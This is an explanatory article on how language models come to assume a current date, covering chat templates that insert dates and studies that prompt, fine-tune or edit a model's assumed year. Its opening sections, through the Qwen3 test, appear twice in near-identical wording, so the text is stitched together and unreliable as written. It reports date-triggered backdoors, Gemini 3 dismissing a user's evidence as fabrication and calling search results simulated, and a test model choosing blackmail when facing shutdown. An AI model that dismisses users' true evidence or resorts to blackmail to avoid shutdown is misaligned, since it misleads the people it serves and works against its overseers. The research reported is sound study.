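# Prompting language models to adopt a different current date

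## How a language model comes to have a date

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the text so far. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of this involves checking a clock, so if a model writes that today is Tuesday, it does so either because its training made "Tuesday" probable or because a person or program included the day in its input.

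The *stated date* is the current date that a prompt gives the model, whether true or false. One line, such as "Today is 3 March 2015", is enough to supply it. Researchers write such lines to test a model's forecasts on events that have already happened, to get answers as of an earlier time, and to imitate writers of the past. The same lines can also trigger misbehaviour that someone has tied to a date. Before a prompt gives it a false date, the model already has a current date of some sort from its training, and often a second one from software that the user never sees.

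### What training leaves behind

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Coverage thins out in the last months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about a month for years afterwards. Developers then *fine-tune* the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text.

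*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) examines where a model's default year comes from. The researchers could study this directly because they used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. They asked for the current year in ten wordings at successive points in training. After pre-training, the answers varied widely. For the smallest model they averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of fifteen years, although the training text ran to the end of 2023. After fine-tuning, all ten wordings produced 2023, which was also the most common year in the fine-tuning examples.

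That could mean the model had picked up the year from those examples, or only that it had become better at following instructions. To find out, the researchers fine-tuned the small model again on altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data, the model settled on 2021. When they instead shifted all four-digit numbers by a constant, the answer shifted too, and a model trained on data moved 200 years forward gave the current year as 2223. Fine-tuning of any kind therefore made the answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determined what the answer was. The retraining covered only one model with a billion parameters, very small by current standards, so the details may not apply to commercial systems.

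A model's *declarative year* is the year it gives when asked what year it is. Its *associative year* is the year at which its choice of verb tense switches from past to present or future. Unlike the declarative year, the associative year comes from pre-training, and the two can differ.

### Dates that software inserts

A language model usually receives a *system prompt* before the user's message. This prompt can come from the developer, the provider or the model's *chat template*, which is code shipped with the model to format messages into its input. Many chat templates also add a date.

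The template for Llama 3.2, a family of open models from Meta, for example, reads the computer's clock each time a request comes in. It puts "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" near the top of the model's input and the current date on the next line, as in "Today Date: 14 Jul 2026". The same question sent two days later therefore produces a different prompt.

The older Llama 3.1 instead has a template that prints a fixed date, 26 July 2024, unless the calling program passes another through a setting named `date_string`. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports this after examining the templates of six open models. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama 3.1 among the models that insert the current date, but the first account is more specific and safer to rely on. Both would be true in practice on a server that passes the current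 date through `date_string`. The six templates compare as follows.

| Model and developer | Where the date comes from | Date format | Cutoff the template prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | Computer's clock | 14 Jul 2026 | December 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Fixed at 26 Jul 2024 unless the caller sets another | 26 Jul 2024 | December 2023 |
| SmolLM3 3B (Hugging Face) | Computer's clock | 14 June 2026 | June 2025 |
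| Granite 3.3 8B (IBM) | Computer's clock, if the caller supplies no system message | July 14, 2026 | April 2024 |
| Mistral Small 24B (Mistral) | Computer's clock, if the caller supplies no system message | 2026-06-17 | 2023-10-01 |
| gpt-oss-20B (OpenAI) | Computer's clock | 2026-06-17 | 2024-06 |

These differences affect anyone who wants to state their own date. With Granite or Mistral, a caller's system message replaces the default one, including the inserted date. With gpt-oss or Llama, the inserted date remains above whatever the caller writes, so a researcher who adds "Today is 3 March 2015" to the system message gives the model two dates. Setting `date_string` where it exists, or editing the template, avoids the conflict.

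A template that reads the clock can still give the model the wrong date. Llama 3.2's template uses 26 July 2024 when it runs under an old release of Transformers, the Hugging Face library that many researchers use to run open models. Zahran and colleagues found the same date in stored prompts from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, for a test of Llama 3.2 on 27 September 2024. They also point out that a misconfigured clock can send 1 January 1970. Test software adds dates as well. OpenAI's simple-evals, a collection of benchmark scripts, writes 1 April 2024 into two of its prompts.

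A template is public, so a user can print the finished prompt and check it for a date. The user can't do this when a company runs the model on its own servers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left the system prompt empty and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could still give the current date. So could Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba whose default template contains no date, when they reached it through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. With an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access, Qwen3 answered that it was July 10, 2026, and said it got this from the context provided.

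I think this test is sound. No model can work out today's date from training text that ended months ago, so a correct answer means the date was in the input.

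## How a language model comes to have a date

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the text so far. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. None of this involves checking a clock. If a model writes that today is Tuesday, either its training made "Tuesday" probable or a person or program put the day in the text it was given.

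The *stated date* is the current date that a prompt gives the model, whether true or false. One line, such as "Today is 3 March 2015", is enough to supply it. Researchers write such lines to test a model's forecasts on events that have already happened, to get answers as of an earlier time, and to imitate writers of the past. The same lines can also trigger misbehaviour that someone has tied to a date. When a prompt gives a false date, the model already has some sort of current date from its training, and often another from software that the user never sees.

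### What training leaves behind

In pre-training, developers train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which this training data contains little or nothing. The last months before the cutoff get thin coverage, because people keep writing about a month for years afterwards. Developers then do *fine-tuning*, in which they train the model further on a smaller set of examples to turn it from a program that continues text into one that answers questions.

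In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) could directly study where a model's default year comes from because they used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. They asked two of the models for the current year in ten different wordings at successive points in training. After pre-training, the answers varied widely. The smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of fifteen years, although the training text ran to December 2023. After fine-tuning, all ten wordings produced 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning examples.

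That could mean the model had picked up the year from those examples, or only that it had become better at following instructions. So the researchers fine-tuned the small model again on altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data, the model consistently answered 2021. When they instead shifted all four-digit numbers by a constant, the answer shifted too. Adding 200 produced a model that gave the current year as 2223. Fine-tuning therefore made the answer consistent even without years in the examples, but when the examples did contain years, those determined which year the model gave. The researchers retrained only one model, with a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the details may not carry over to commercial systems.

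A model's *declarative year* is the year it gives when asked what year it is. Its *associative year* is the year at which its choice of verb tense switches from past to present or future. Unlike the declarative year, the associative year comes from pre-training, and the two can differ.

### Dates that software inserts

A model usually receives a *system prompt* before the user's message. The developer, the provider or the model's chat template supplies this text. A *chat template* is code that comes with a model and formats messages into its input, and many templates also add a date.

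For example, the template for Llama 3.2, a family of open models from Meta, reads the computer's clock each time a request comes in. It puts "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" near the top of the model's input and the current date on the line below, in the form "Today Date: 14 Jul 2026". The same question sent two days later therefore produces a different prompt.

The older Llama 3.1 template instead gives the date as 26 July 2024, whatever the actual date, unless the calling program passes another one through a setting named `date_string`. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports this after examining the templates of six open models. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama 3.1 among the models that insert the current date, but the first account is more specific and safer to rely on. The two descriptions would both be true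 in practice if a server passed the day's date through the setting. The six templates compare as follows.

| Model and developer | Where the date comes from | Date format | Cutoff the template prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | Computer's clock | 14 Jul 2026 | December 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Fixed at 26 Jul 2024 unless the caller sets another | 26 Jul 2024 | December 2023 |
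| SmolLM3 3B (Hugging Face) | Computer's clock | 14 June 2026 | June 2025 |
| Granite 3.3 8B (IBM) | Computer's clock, if the caller supplies no system message | July 14, 2026 | April 2024 |
| Mistral Small 24B (Mistral) | Computer's clock, if the caller supplies no system message | 2026-06-17 | 2023-10-01 |
| gpt-oss-20B (OpenAI) | Computer's clock | 2026-06-17 | 2024-06 |

With Granite or Mistral, a caller's system message replaces the default one, including the inserted date. With gpt-oss or Llama, the inserted date stays above whatever the caller writes, so a researcher who types "Today is 3 March 2015" into the system message gives the model two dates. Setting `date_string` where it exists, or editing the template, avoids this conflict.

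Even a template that reads the clock can give the wrong date. Llama 3.2's template falls back to 26 July 2024 when it runs under an old release of Transformers, the Hugging Face library that many researchers use to run open models. Zahran and colleagues found the same date in stored prompts from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, for a test of Llama 3.2 run on 27 September 2024. They also point out that a misconfigured clock can give the date as 1 January 1970. Test software adds dates as well. OpenAI's simple-evals, a collection of benchmark scripts, writes 1 April 2024 into two of its prompts.

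Templates are public, so a user can print the finished prompt and check it for a date, but not when a company runs the model on its own servers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could give the current date although nothing they had sent contained it. They got the same result from Qwen3, an open Alibaba model whose default template has no date, when they used it through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. With an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access, Qwen3's response gave the date as July 10, 2026, and attributed it to the context provided.

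A correct answer in this test means that the date was in the input, because no model can work out today's date from training text that ended months ago. The test doesn't show how the date was worded or where it appeared, and a wrong answer wouldn't prove that the input had no date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also looked for other changing details, such as the user's location, and found none in the models and services they examined. The inserted date matters even for questions that have nothing to do with time, because changing it alone switches some answers between right and wrong.

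The remaining source is what the model reads while it works, such as search results, a dated email, or the output of a command that prints the time. The dates in these usually match the inserted date, but may differ from the date implied by the model's training.

### When the prompt and the training disagree

In September 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the key events of December 2024. The response placed that month in the future, although the model's documented knowledge cutoff was June 2025 and its training data should have run half a year further. Van Adrichem and colleagues, who quote his post on X, cite it as a case of a model misidentifying its own cutoff. The OLMo 2 experiments suggest a possible cause, though applying it to Nano Banana is only a guess. If the fine-tuning examples mostly contain an earlier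 year, a model's default date can be earlier than the latest text in its training data.

Two months later, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now runs Eureka Labs, had a similar but more persistent problem with Google's Gemini 3. He had access to the model a day before its release, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, and told it that the year was 2025. He complained in a post that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". According to the news site Storyboard18, Gemini 3 put the year at 2024, and when Karpathy supplied news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, its replies dismissed them as fabrications and pointed to supposed signs of AI manipulation. He had forgotten to switch on the search tool. Once he did, the model retrieved the current headlines, and its replies accepted the date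 and described the model as suffering from "temporal shock".

The press reports retell one man's account of one session, so they add detail but no independent confirmation. The model received both the pasted articles and the search results as input, but only the search results changed its answer. Its training may have favoured tool output over a user's claims, but one anecdote is not enough to establish that.

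Search did not solve the problem either. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post with examples from February 2026, examines the reasoning text that Gemini 3 Pro writes before it answers. When asked who led the Department of War, the model gave the right name, but in its reasoning it treated the news items it had found as satire or an alternate reality. For a question about the vice president, its reasoning text described the search results as "almost certainly simulated". The model also treated the current time given in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test, although that date was correct and consistent with the search results.

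The post reports that the final answers were nearly always reasonable and that the harm was mostly wasted time and tokens. It gives no count, though the first question its author thought of produced the pattern. One commenter raised a plausible but untested explanation, that training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, may have made Gemini treat surprising input as suspicious.

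Smaller open models also dispute dates if they are strange enough. When Zahran and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 the date 1 July 1963, it replied that this was not a valid date and came before the birth of the computer. Llama 3.1 objected to a date in the year 3846. In both models' templates, the line above the date gives December 2023 as the knowledge cutoff, so a 1963 date makes the prompt contradict itself.

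### Three instructions that look alike

Someone trying to change a model's date may want any of three things, and can easily ask for the wrong one.

*Stating another current date* changes what counts as now. For example, a model given the prompt "Today is 3 March 2015. How old is someone born in June 1980?" should answer 34. The instruction doesn't limit what the model may know, and the date can also be in the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the line "The current year is [target year]" with every year from 1900 to 2250.

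A *prompted knowledge cutoff* is an instruction telling a model to answer as if it knew of nothing after a given date. Some papers call this simulated ignorance. For example, a prompt might say, "Answer as if you knew nothing of events after 3 March 2015. Which country won the most recent men's football World Cup?" The answer should be Germany, which won in 2014. If the model names France, which won in 2018, the answer shows *leakage*, meaning that it contains knowledge from after the stated date. The instruction can only move the cutoff earlier, because it can't supply events that the training data lacks.

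An instruction to ignore events after 3 March 2015 can be confused with the statement "Today is 3 March 2015" because both should lead the model to answer the World Cup question with Germany. The question about age distinguishes them, since an instruction to ignore later events gives the model no reason to calculate a person's age as of 2015.

*Asking the model to speak as someone from a past period* could mean using a prompt such as "You are the editor of a London newspaper in 1890. Write a column on electric light in the home." This implies both a date and ignorance of everything since, and it also calls for the vocabulary, opinions and writing style of the period. A researcher who checks only for leakage would accept a column that contains no fact later than 1890 but still reads like something from the 2020s.

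### What people use a changed date for

Most uses are benign:

- keeping a deployed model current, so that "last year" and "next Friday" come out right
- testing forecasts on past events whose outcome the researcher already knows
- getting facts as of an earlier date, such as who held an office in 2012
- simulating writers of a past period
- *pinning*, which means fixing the stated date so that repeated runs receive the same prompt

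Others serve an attacker, or a researcher who wants to know what an attacker could do:

- setting off a *backdoor*, behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears; a date can be the trigger
- degrading a model through its clock, since a far-off date lowers Llama 3.2's accuracy, although, as Zahran and colleagues note, anyone who controls the clock usually has wider access already

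## Stating another year and checking whether the model adopts it

All of these uses need the stated date to affect what the model writes, not only its reply when someone asks for the date. If a prompt gives the year as 1988 and the user asks what year it is, the model can answer correctly by copying the year from the prompt. But if it later writes "In 2005 there was a change in the law", it is not writing as if the year were 1988.

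Van Adrichem and colleagues, whose retraining experiments on OLMo 2 are described above, measured both kinds of response. They then tried to change the year the model assumed by prompting it, fine-tuning it, and editing its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Each approach could change the answer to the direct question, but none reliably changed both that answer and the verb tenses.

### Two measures of the current year

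To find the declarative year, the researchers ask the model for the current year in ten wordings, such as "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a short summary, log the current year at the top." They take the model's most probable answer to each, average the years and round to a whole number. This makes the test strict, because one outlying answer can change the result. If nine answers are 1988 and one is 2023, the result is 1992, which counts as a miss.

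To find the associative year, the researchers give the model an unfinished sentence such as "In 1960 there" for every year in a range and look at the probabilities for the next word. They add up the probabilities of "was" and "were" for the past tense, and of "is", "are" and "will" for the present and future. The associative year is the first year for which the past-tense total is smaller than the other total. Present and future share a total because English often uses one form for both. For example, "In 2025 there is" could continue with "an election scheduled". In each of thirteen models, these five words received more than 90% of the probability on average.

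The switch from past to present or future tense also appeared with other sentences, such as "In the magic show in 1960, there magically". The researchers also tried twelve sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The party was fun in 1960", and compared the probability of the whole sentence in each tense. These results are weaker support because the sentences became more probable towards the knowledge cutoff and much less probable after it in both tenses, which could reflect how often people write about each year as well as which tense they use.

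Without any stated date, the associative year is a good estimate of the knowledge cutoff. Across thirteen pre-trained models without fine-tuning, it missed the real cutoff by about ten months on average. An older method, which looks for the month whose text the model predicts best, missed by 2.7 years. Adding a month to the sentence ("In 2023 May there") reduced the average error to nine months. More than half of that error came from one model, OLMo 2 7B, whose result was January 2029, five years after its training data ended.

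### Scoring the tenses in every year

The associative year records a single crossing point. A model could favour the past tense only slightly in the years before that point, or cross back later. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore also compute a cross-entropy to check the tense in every year of the range.

If the prompt gives the year as 1988, the right tense is the past for every year before 1988, and the present or future from 1988 onwards. For each year *y*, let *p(y)* be the probability that the model gives to the right tense, after scaling the two totals so that they add up to 1. With *N* years in the range, the score is

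score = −(1/*N*) × sum of ln *p(y)* over all *N* years

A score of 0 would mean the model gave the right tense a probability of 1 in every year. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, so the calculations here assume the usual natural logarithm.

Take the year 2005 with these invented probabilities for the word after "In 2005 there":

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| was | 0.60 |
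| were | 0.12 |
| is | 0.04 |
| are | 0.02 |
| will | 0.12 |
| anything else | 0.10 |

The model assigns a probability of 0.72 to the past tense and a combined 0.18 to the present and future tenses. Dividing both by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.80 and 0.20. Since the prompt gives the year as 1988, 2005 is in the future, and the correct tense has a probability of 0.20. The year 2005 therefore adds −ln 0.20, or about 1.61, to the sum over years. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would add −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. A model that split its probability evenly between the tenses for every year would score 0.69 overall, which is a useful baseline for the results.

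### What the prompt changed

The main prompting experiment used two versions of OLMo 2 1B, the same model as in the retraining experiments. The researchers fine-tuned one version normally and the other with the line "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt throughout. They then gave both versions the same line with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 and counted how often each measure exactly matched the year in the prompt.

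| Version of OLMo 2 1B | Declarative year correct | Average error of declarative year | Associative year correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% | 6.82 years | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a year in the system prompt | 94.6% | 0.45 years | 1.7% |

Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures, 51.3% and 1.1% for the ordinary version and 94.0% and 2.0% for the specially prepared one. The differences amount to one or two of the 351 years. More importantly, the 94.6% in the paper's abstract is for the specially prepared model. For a small model without that preparation, a line in the prompt changed the declarative year to the right value only about half the time.

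Even the few correct associative years are weak evidence that the prompt worked. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave, so it could match at most twelve of the 351 targets (3.4%), all of them close to the model's default.

The results for individual targets follow the same pattern. Given 1988, the specially fine-tuned model had a declarative year of 1988 and an associative year of 2022. For 2058, the two years were 2058 and 2030. For 2029, both measures matched the target, but the cross-entropy was 0.91, worse than an even split between the tenses would give. The special fine-tuning taught the model to repeat the year in its prompt but made its choice of tense slightly worse, raising the cross-entropy for all eight targets that the paper reports in detail.

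The result for 2223 is harder to interpret. With that year in the prompt, the ordinary model had an associative year of 2023, 200 years too early, but its cross-entropy was only 0.30. If it had favoured the present or future tense in all 200 years from 2023 to 2222, its cross-entropy would have been at least 0.39. It must therefore have favoured the past tense in some of those years, as the prompt required. The associative year doesn't reflect this because it is based only on the first crossing. The paper doesn't report the same model's cross-entropy without the prompt, so it is unclear whether the prompt caused the model to favour the past tense in those years.

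The gap between the measures likely exists because the model can give the current year just by copying the number in the prompt, while choosing a tense takes more steps. After "In 2005 there", the model has to compare 2005 with the year in the prompt and let the result override a very common pattern in its training text.

### Larger models

Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the prompting test on OLMo 2 7B and on nine newer models from two families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

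| Model | Declarative year correct | Associative year correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The largest Qwen model had the best associative result, 53.3%, compared with 1.7% for the small OLMo model, so not every model fails almost completely. But 53.3% is still well short of reliable, given that the same Qwen model got the declarative year right every time.

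The table doesn't show whether still larger models would do better. Larger models didn't consistently do better in either family. Qwen3.5 2B did much better on tense than the 4B and 9B versions, and Gemma 3 4B did better than the 27B version. No model in the test has more than 27 billion parameters, and the table has no results for the large commercial models that most people use.

Exact matching may also understate how well some models adopt the stated year. People often write "In 2015 there were" during 2015 itself. If a model fully adopted the stated year but used the past tense for it, its associative year would be one year too late for every target, and it would score 0%. The near-zero results for Qwen3.5 4B and 9B could come from this use of the past tense or from an associative year that barely moves. The percentages alone can't distinguish the two. The cross-entropy would help, but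 the paper doesn't report it for these models.

Some of the declarative results are also hard to explain. Gemma 3 27B fails to repeat a year from its prompt 70% of the time, while the 12B version almost never fails. This may be partly because several of the ten wordings ask for a story or a summary, and one answer set in another year can skew the average. The paper doesn't investigate the difference.

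Finally, the associative test measures only the next word. A model that writes out its reasoning first might well conclude that 2005 is in the future when the prompt gives the year as 1988. The test shows what the model does without such reasoning, which is most relevant to long passages of ordinary prose, where it doesn't work out each tense.

### Where the two years come from

The associative year comes from pre-training. OLMo 2 is pre-trained in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. The 1B model's associative year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. For the 7B model, it went from 2022 to 2024.

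Simple counting gives similar results. The researchers searched samples of the training text for phrases such as "In 2019 there was" and recorded which tense followed each year. The counts implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. This suggests that the model learns its tenses from how often each year appears with each verb. Pre-training fixed the associative year, and later training barely changed it.

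When fine-tuning made the declarative year consistent, the probability that the 1B model assigned to its chosen year also rose, from 6% to 60%.

To find out what happens inside the model, the researchers searched for a single direction in OLMo 2 7B's *activations* that determines the tense. Activations are lists of numbers, one list for each token, that the model updates at every layer. The researchers ran the model on one sentence, such as "In 1960, there", and on another with a different year. They then copied the value along that direction from the second run into the first and checked whether the tense changed to suit the second year.

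They found such a direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. Several controls support the finding:

- A randomly chosen direction succeeded in only 14% of cases, the share in which the two years called for the same tense anyway.
- The same search failed completely on a model with random weights, so the search method doesn't produce the effect by itself.
- Copying values from phrases without a year, such as "In summary there", mostly had no effect and never succeeded in more than 46% of cases.

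Numbers from arithmetic problems, such as the 1876 in "100 + 200 + 1876 is", worked more than 90% of the time in several early layers, but not in the last ones. The direction seems at first to represent any number that looks like a year, and only in later layers to depend on whether the number is a date.

A second experiment switched off parts of the model by setting their output to zero. For the tense task, this had the largest effect in the early layers at the year and in the later layers at the final token, which fits the copying experiment. For the declarative year, the researchers compared four wordings, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The important layers and tokens varied between wordings, and the most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, regardless of its meaning. The researchers conclude that the declarative year has no consistent mechanism.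 The experiment shows only that this method didn't find one, but it makes it unlikely that the model reads the current year from the same place for both tasks.

### Changing the year by retraining or editing

If a prompt can't move both years, changing the model itself might. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2 1B with the fine-tuning on shifted years described earlier and with two methods that edit specific weights directly. They used ROME, which overwrites a single fact, on sentences ending in "The current year is", and MEMIT, which changes many associations at once, on the link between years and tenses. For MEMIT they used sentences such as "In 1995 she", so that the test sentences were new to the model.

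The table gives the declarative year followed by the associative year for each target. None of these tests had a year in the prompt.

| Target | Fine-tuning on shifted years | ROME, aimed at the declarative year | MEMIT, aimed at the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
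| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the declarative year to within a year of every target. The associative year exactly matched only one target, 2029. It moved forward for 2041 and 2058 but never earlier than 2020, even when the fine-tuning examples placed the present in 1988. Those two forward shifts also had the worst cross-entropies in the comparison, 1.24 and 1.52. The crossing point had moved to roughly the right place, but over the full range the model's tenses had become worse than an even split.

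Pre-training probably explains why fine-tuning fails. The model has already seen a vast number of sentences that link particular years with particular tenses, and a comparatively small set of question-and-answer examples does little to undo those associations.

The two kinds of editing fail for a different reason, which is that each changes the measure it was designed to change but leaves the other almost where it was. This is what one would expect if the model handles the two tasks in different places. The MEMIT edit, for example, brings the associative year to within six years of every target, with cross-entropies of 0.10 or less. The obvious next step is to apply both edits to one model, which the paper doesn't report. Even if that worked on both tasks, the model might still use its old year in a third, such as calculating someone's age.

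### Does the model believe a claim in its prompt?

A model might pass all of these tests and still treat the stated date as pretend. An actor in a play set in 1988 will also give the year as 1988 and speak of 2005 as the future. This makes no difference if the model only needs to work out the date of "next Friday". It matters when a researcher gives a model a false date to find out how it would behave on that date, because a model that is only playing along may behave differently when the date is real.

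Researchers who study this use "belief" as shorthand for something they can test. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) look for three signs that a model believes a false fact: it uses the fact in related tasks, it maintains the fact when challenged, and its activations resemble those for facts it learned in pre-training. They tested 24 false facts on Llama 3.3 70B. For each one, another model wrote twenty system prompts meant to make the fact as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the best prompt.

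Prompted models often passed tests of whether they would apply a fact they had been told, such as using 450°F in code for a smart oven after being told that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. But when the researchers told the model to answer by what it actually believed, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns, it often dropped the fact. Fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true worked better, except for facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

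The challenge test has a weakness when the fact is in the prompt, because the fact and the challenge are then both text that the model has just received. If the model follows the fact at first and the challenge later, it may just be following the most recent instruction, so the switch is little evidence of which it would otherwise treat as true. Evidence from activations helps because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

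In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) collected such evidence for prompts similar to a change of date. They had models play people from the past, such as Charles Darwin in 1882, using a system prompt that described who the person was, when they lived, how they spoke and what they could know. They then applied a *truth probe* to claims that are false today but that the person would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations.

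Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the historical person in every test answer, but the prompts did little to move the false claims towards the true ones, as measured by the probe. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers for each person had little more effect, raising the false claims by 0.05 on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1.

The prompts did affect the activations in one way. When the model was in character, the probe's scores fell less for false claims the person would have accepted than for false claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected. So the activations reflected which beliefs suited the role, but didn't represent those beliefs as true. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that a truth probe may partly measure something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

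### Training a model to accept facts in its prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to treat a claim in its prompt as something it knows. Fine-tuning a separate model for every false fact is expensive, so they wanted one model that would accept any fact placed inside a special tag in its system prompt.

They started with 10,280 false facts written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, divided evenly into four categories:

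- *egregious*: facts that contradict common knowledge, such as light travelling slower than sound
- *subtle*: facts that only an expert would recognise as false, such as a wrong account of how Newton first stated his second law
- *before the knowledge cutoff*: false versions of real events from the period covered by the training data, such as a wrong mass for the Higgs boson in the 2012 announcement
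- *after the knowledge cutoff*: invented events from a later time, such as the discovery of a new fundamental force in March 2026

Sutradhar and Roger had another model write several hundred news articles, textbook passages and other documents for each fact, all of which assumed the fact was true. They then trained Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, to produce each document when given the corresponding fact in the tag. They added true facts and ordinary questions so that the model wouldn't treat everything in the tag as false or bring up a fact where it was irrelevant. They tested the trained model on facts that weren't in the training data.

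The main measure, the *belief rate*, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. A response that uses a phrase such as "the provided facts state" counts as a failure, even if the phrase appears only in the model's written reasoning.

By this measure, the original model rarely believed the facts. In one test with 80 facts, it acted on the fact in 30% of responses, but only 8% of all responses did so without mentioning the prompt. In harder tasks that required it to use the fact, it mentioned the prompt almost every time it acted on the fact. Training raised the belief rate on simple questions about new facts from 9% for the original model to 86% for a model trained on ten thousand facts.

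Facts from after the cutoff were an exception. In every type of test, the trained model did worse on them than a model fine-tuned on the individual fact, even though nothing in the training data contradicts them. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no earlier knowledge of these events, so it attributes them to the prompt. A model may treat a stated date later than the cutoff the same way, since that too could only have come from the prompt.

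Sutradhar and Roger then added a stage of *reinforcement learning*, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. They also tested whether each version would keep asserting the fact after a user twice insisted that it was wrong. The original model accepted the fact at the start and still asserted it at the end in 0.6% of conversations. This rose to 47% after training on documents and 55% after reinforcement learning.

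The reward makes the belief rate harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without any other change. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge this, so they also examined the activations. Their method translates the activations in each middle layer into words and counts how many of the top ten are words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model averaged about 0.53 such words per layer just after a false fact in the tag, compared with 0.007 after a true one. After training on documents, the averages were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. This is better evidence than the belief rate, because the training didn't reward lowering the count. However, the count also fell for false statements outside the tag, so the training seems to have made the model less likely to register falsehoods in its system prompt generally.

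The method may also be less effective on larger models. When Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3.6-27B on documents, it acted on false facts about 90% of the time. But at most 20% of responses did so without mentioning the prompt, so most of the apparent belief was the model openly following the tag.

None of this shows that the method would work for a date. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believes what it is told about its own situation, which includes the current date. Their closest test used a scenario in which an email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. After both stages of training, Qwen3.6-27B chose blackmail in 8 of 120 runs when they told it in the tag that the scenario was a real deployment, compared with 13 of 120 without that statement. This difference is too small to show an effect.

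One of their examples does involve the current year. The tag contained the false fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, and the question was how old the company would be this year. The trained model accepted 1995 but assumed the current year was 2023, so it answered 28. The false fact had not changed the model's default year, and the mistake would be easy to miss because the model was never asked for the year.

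### Checks to run on a model

The prompt should contain only one current date, and this should be checked before any test because a chat template may have added another. Every check should also be run once without the stated date. If the result is the same with and without it, stating the date had no effect, even if the answer is right.

The first test is to ask the model for the year in several wordings, each in a fresh conversation, and to read the answers individually instead of averaging them. At least one request should call for the year indirectly, such as by asking for a diary entry with the date at the top. A correct answer shows only that the model can repeat the date. A wrong answer usually means that the model has missed the date in the prompt or is rejecting it, and further tests are of little use until that is fixed.

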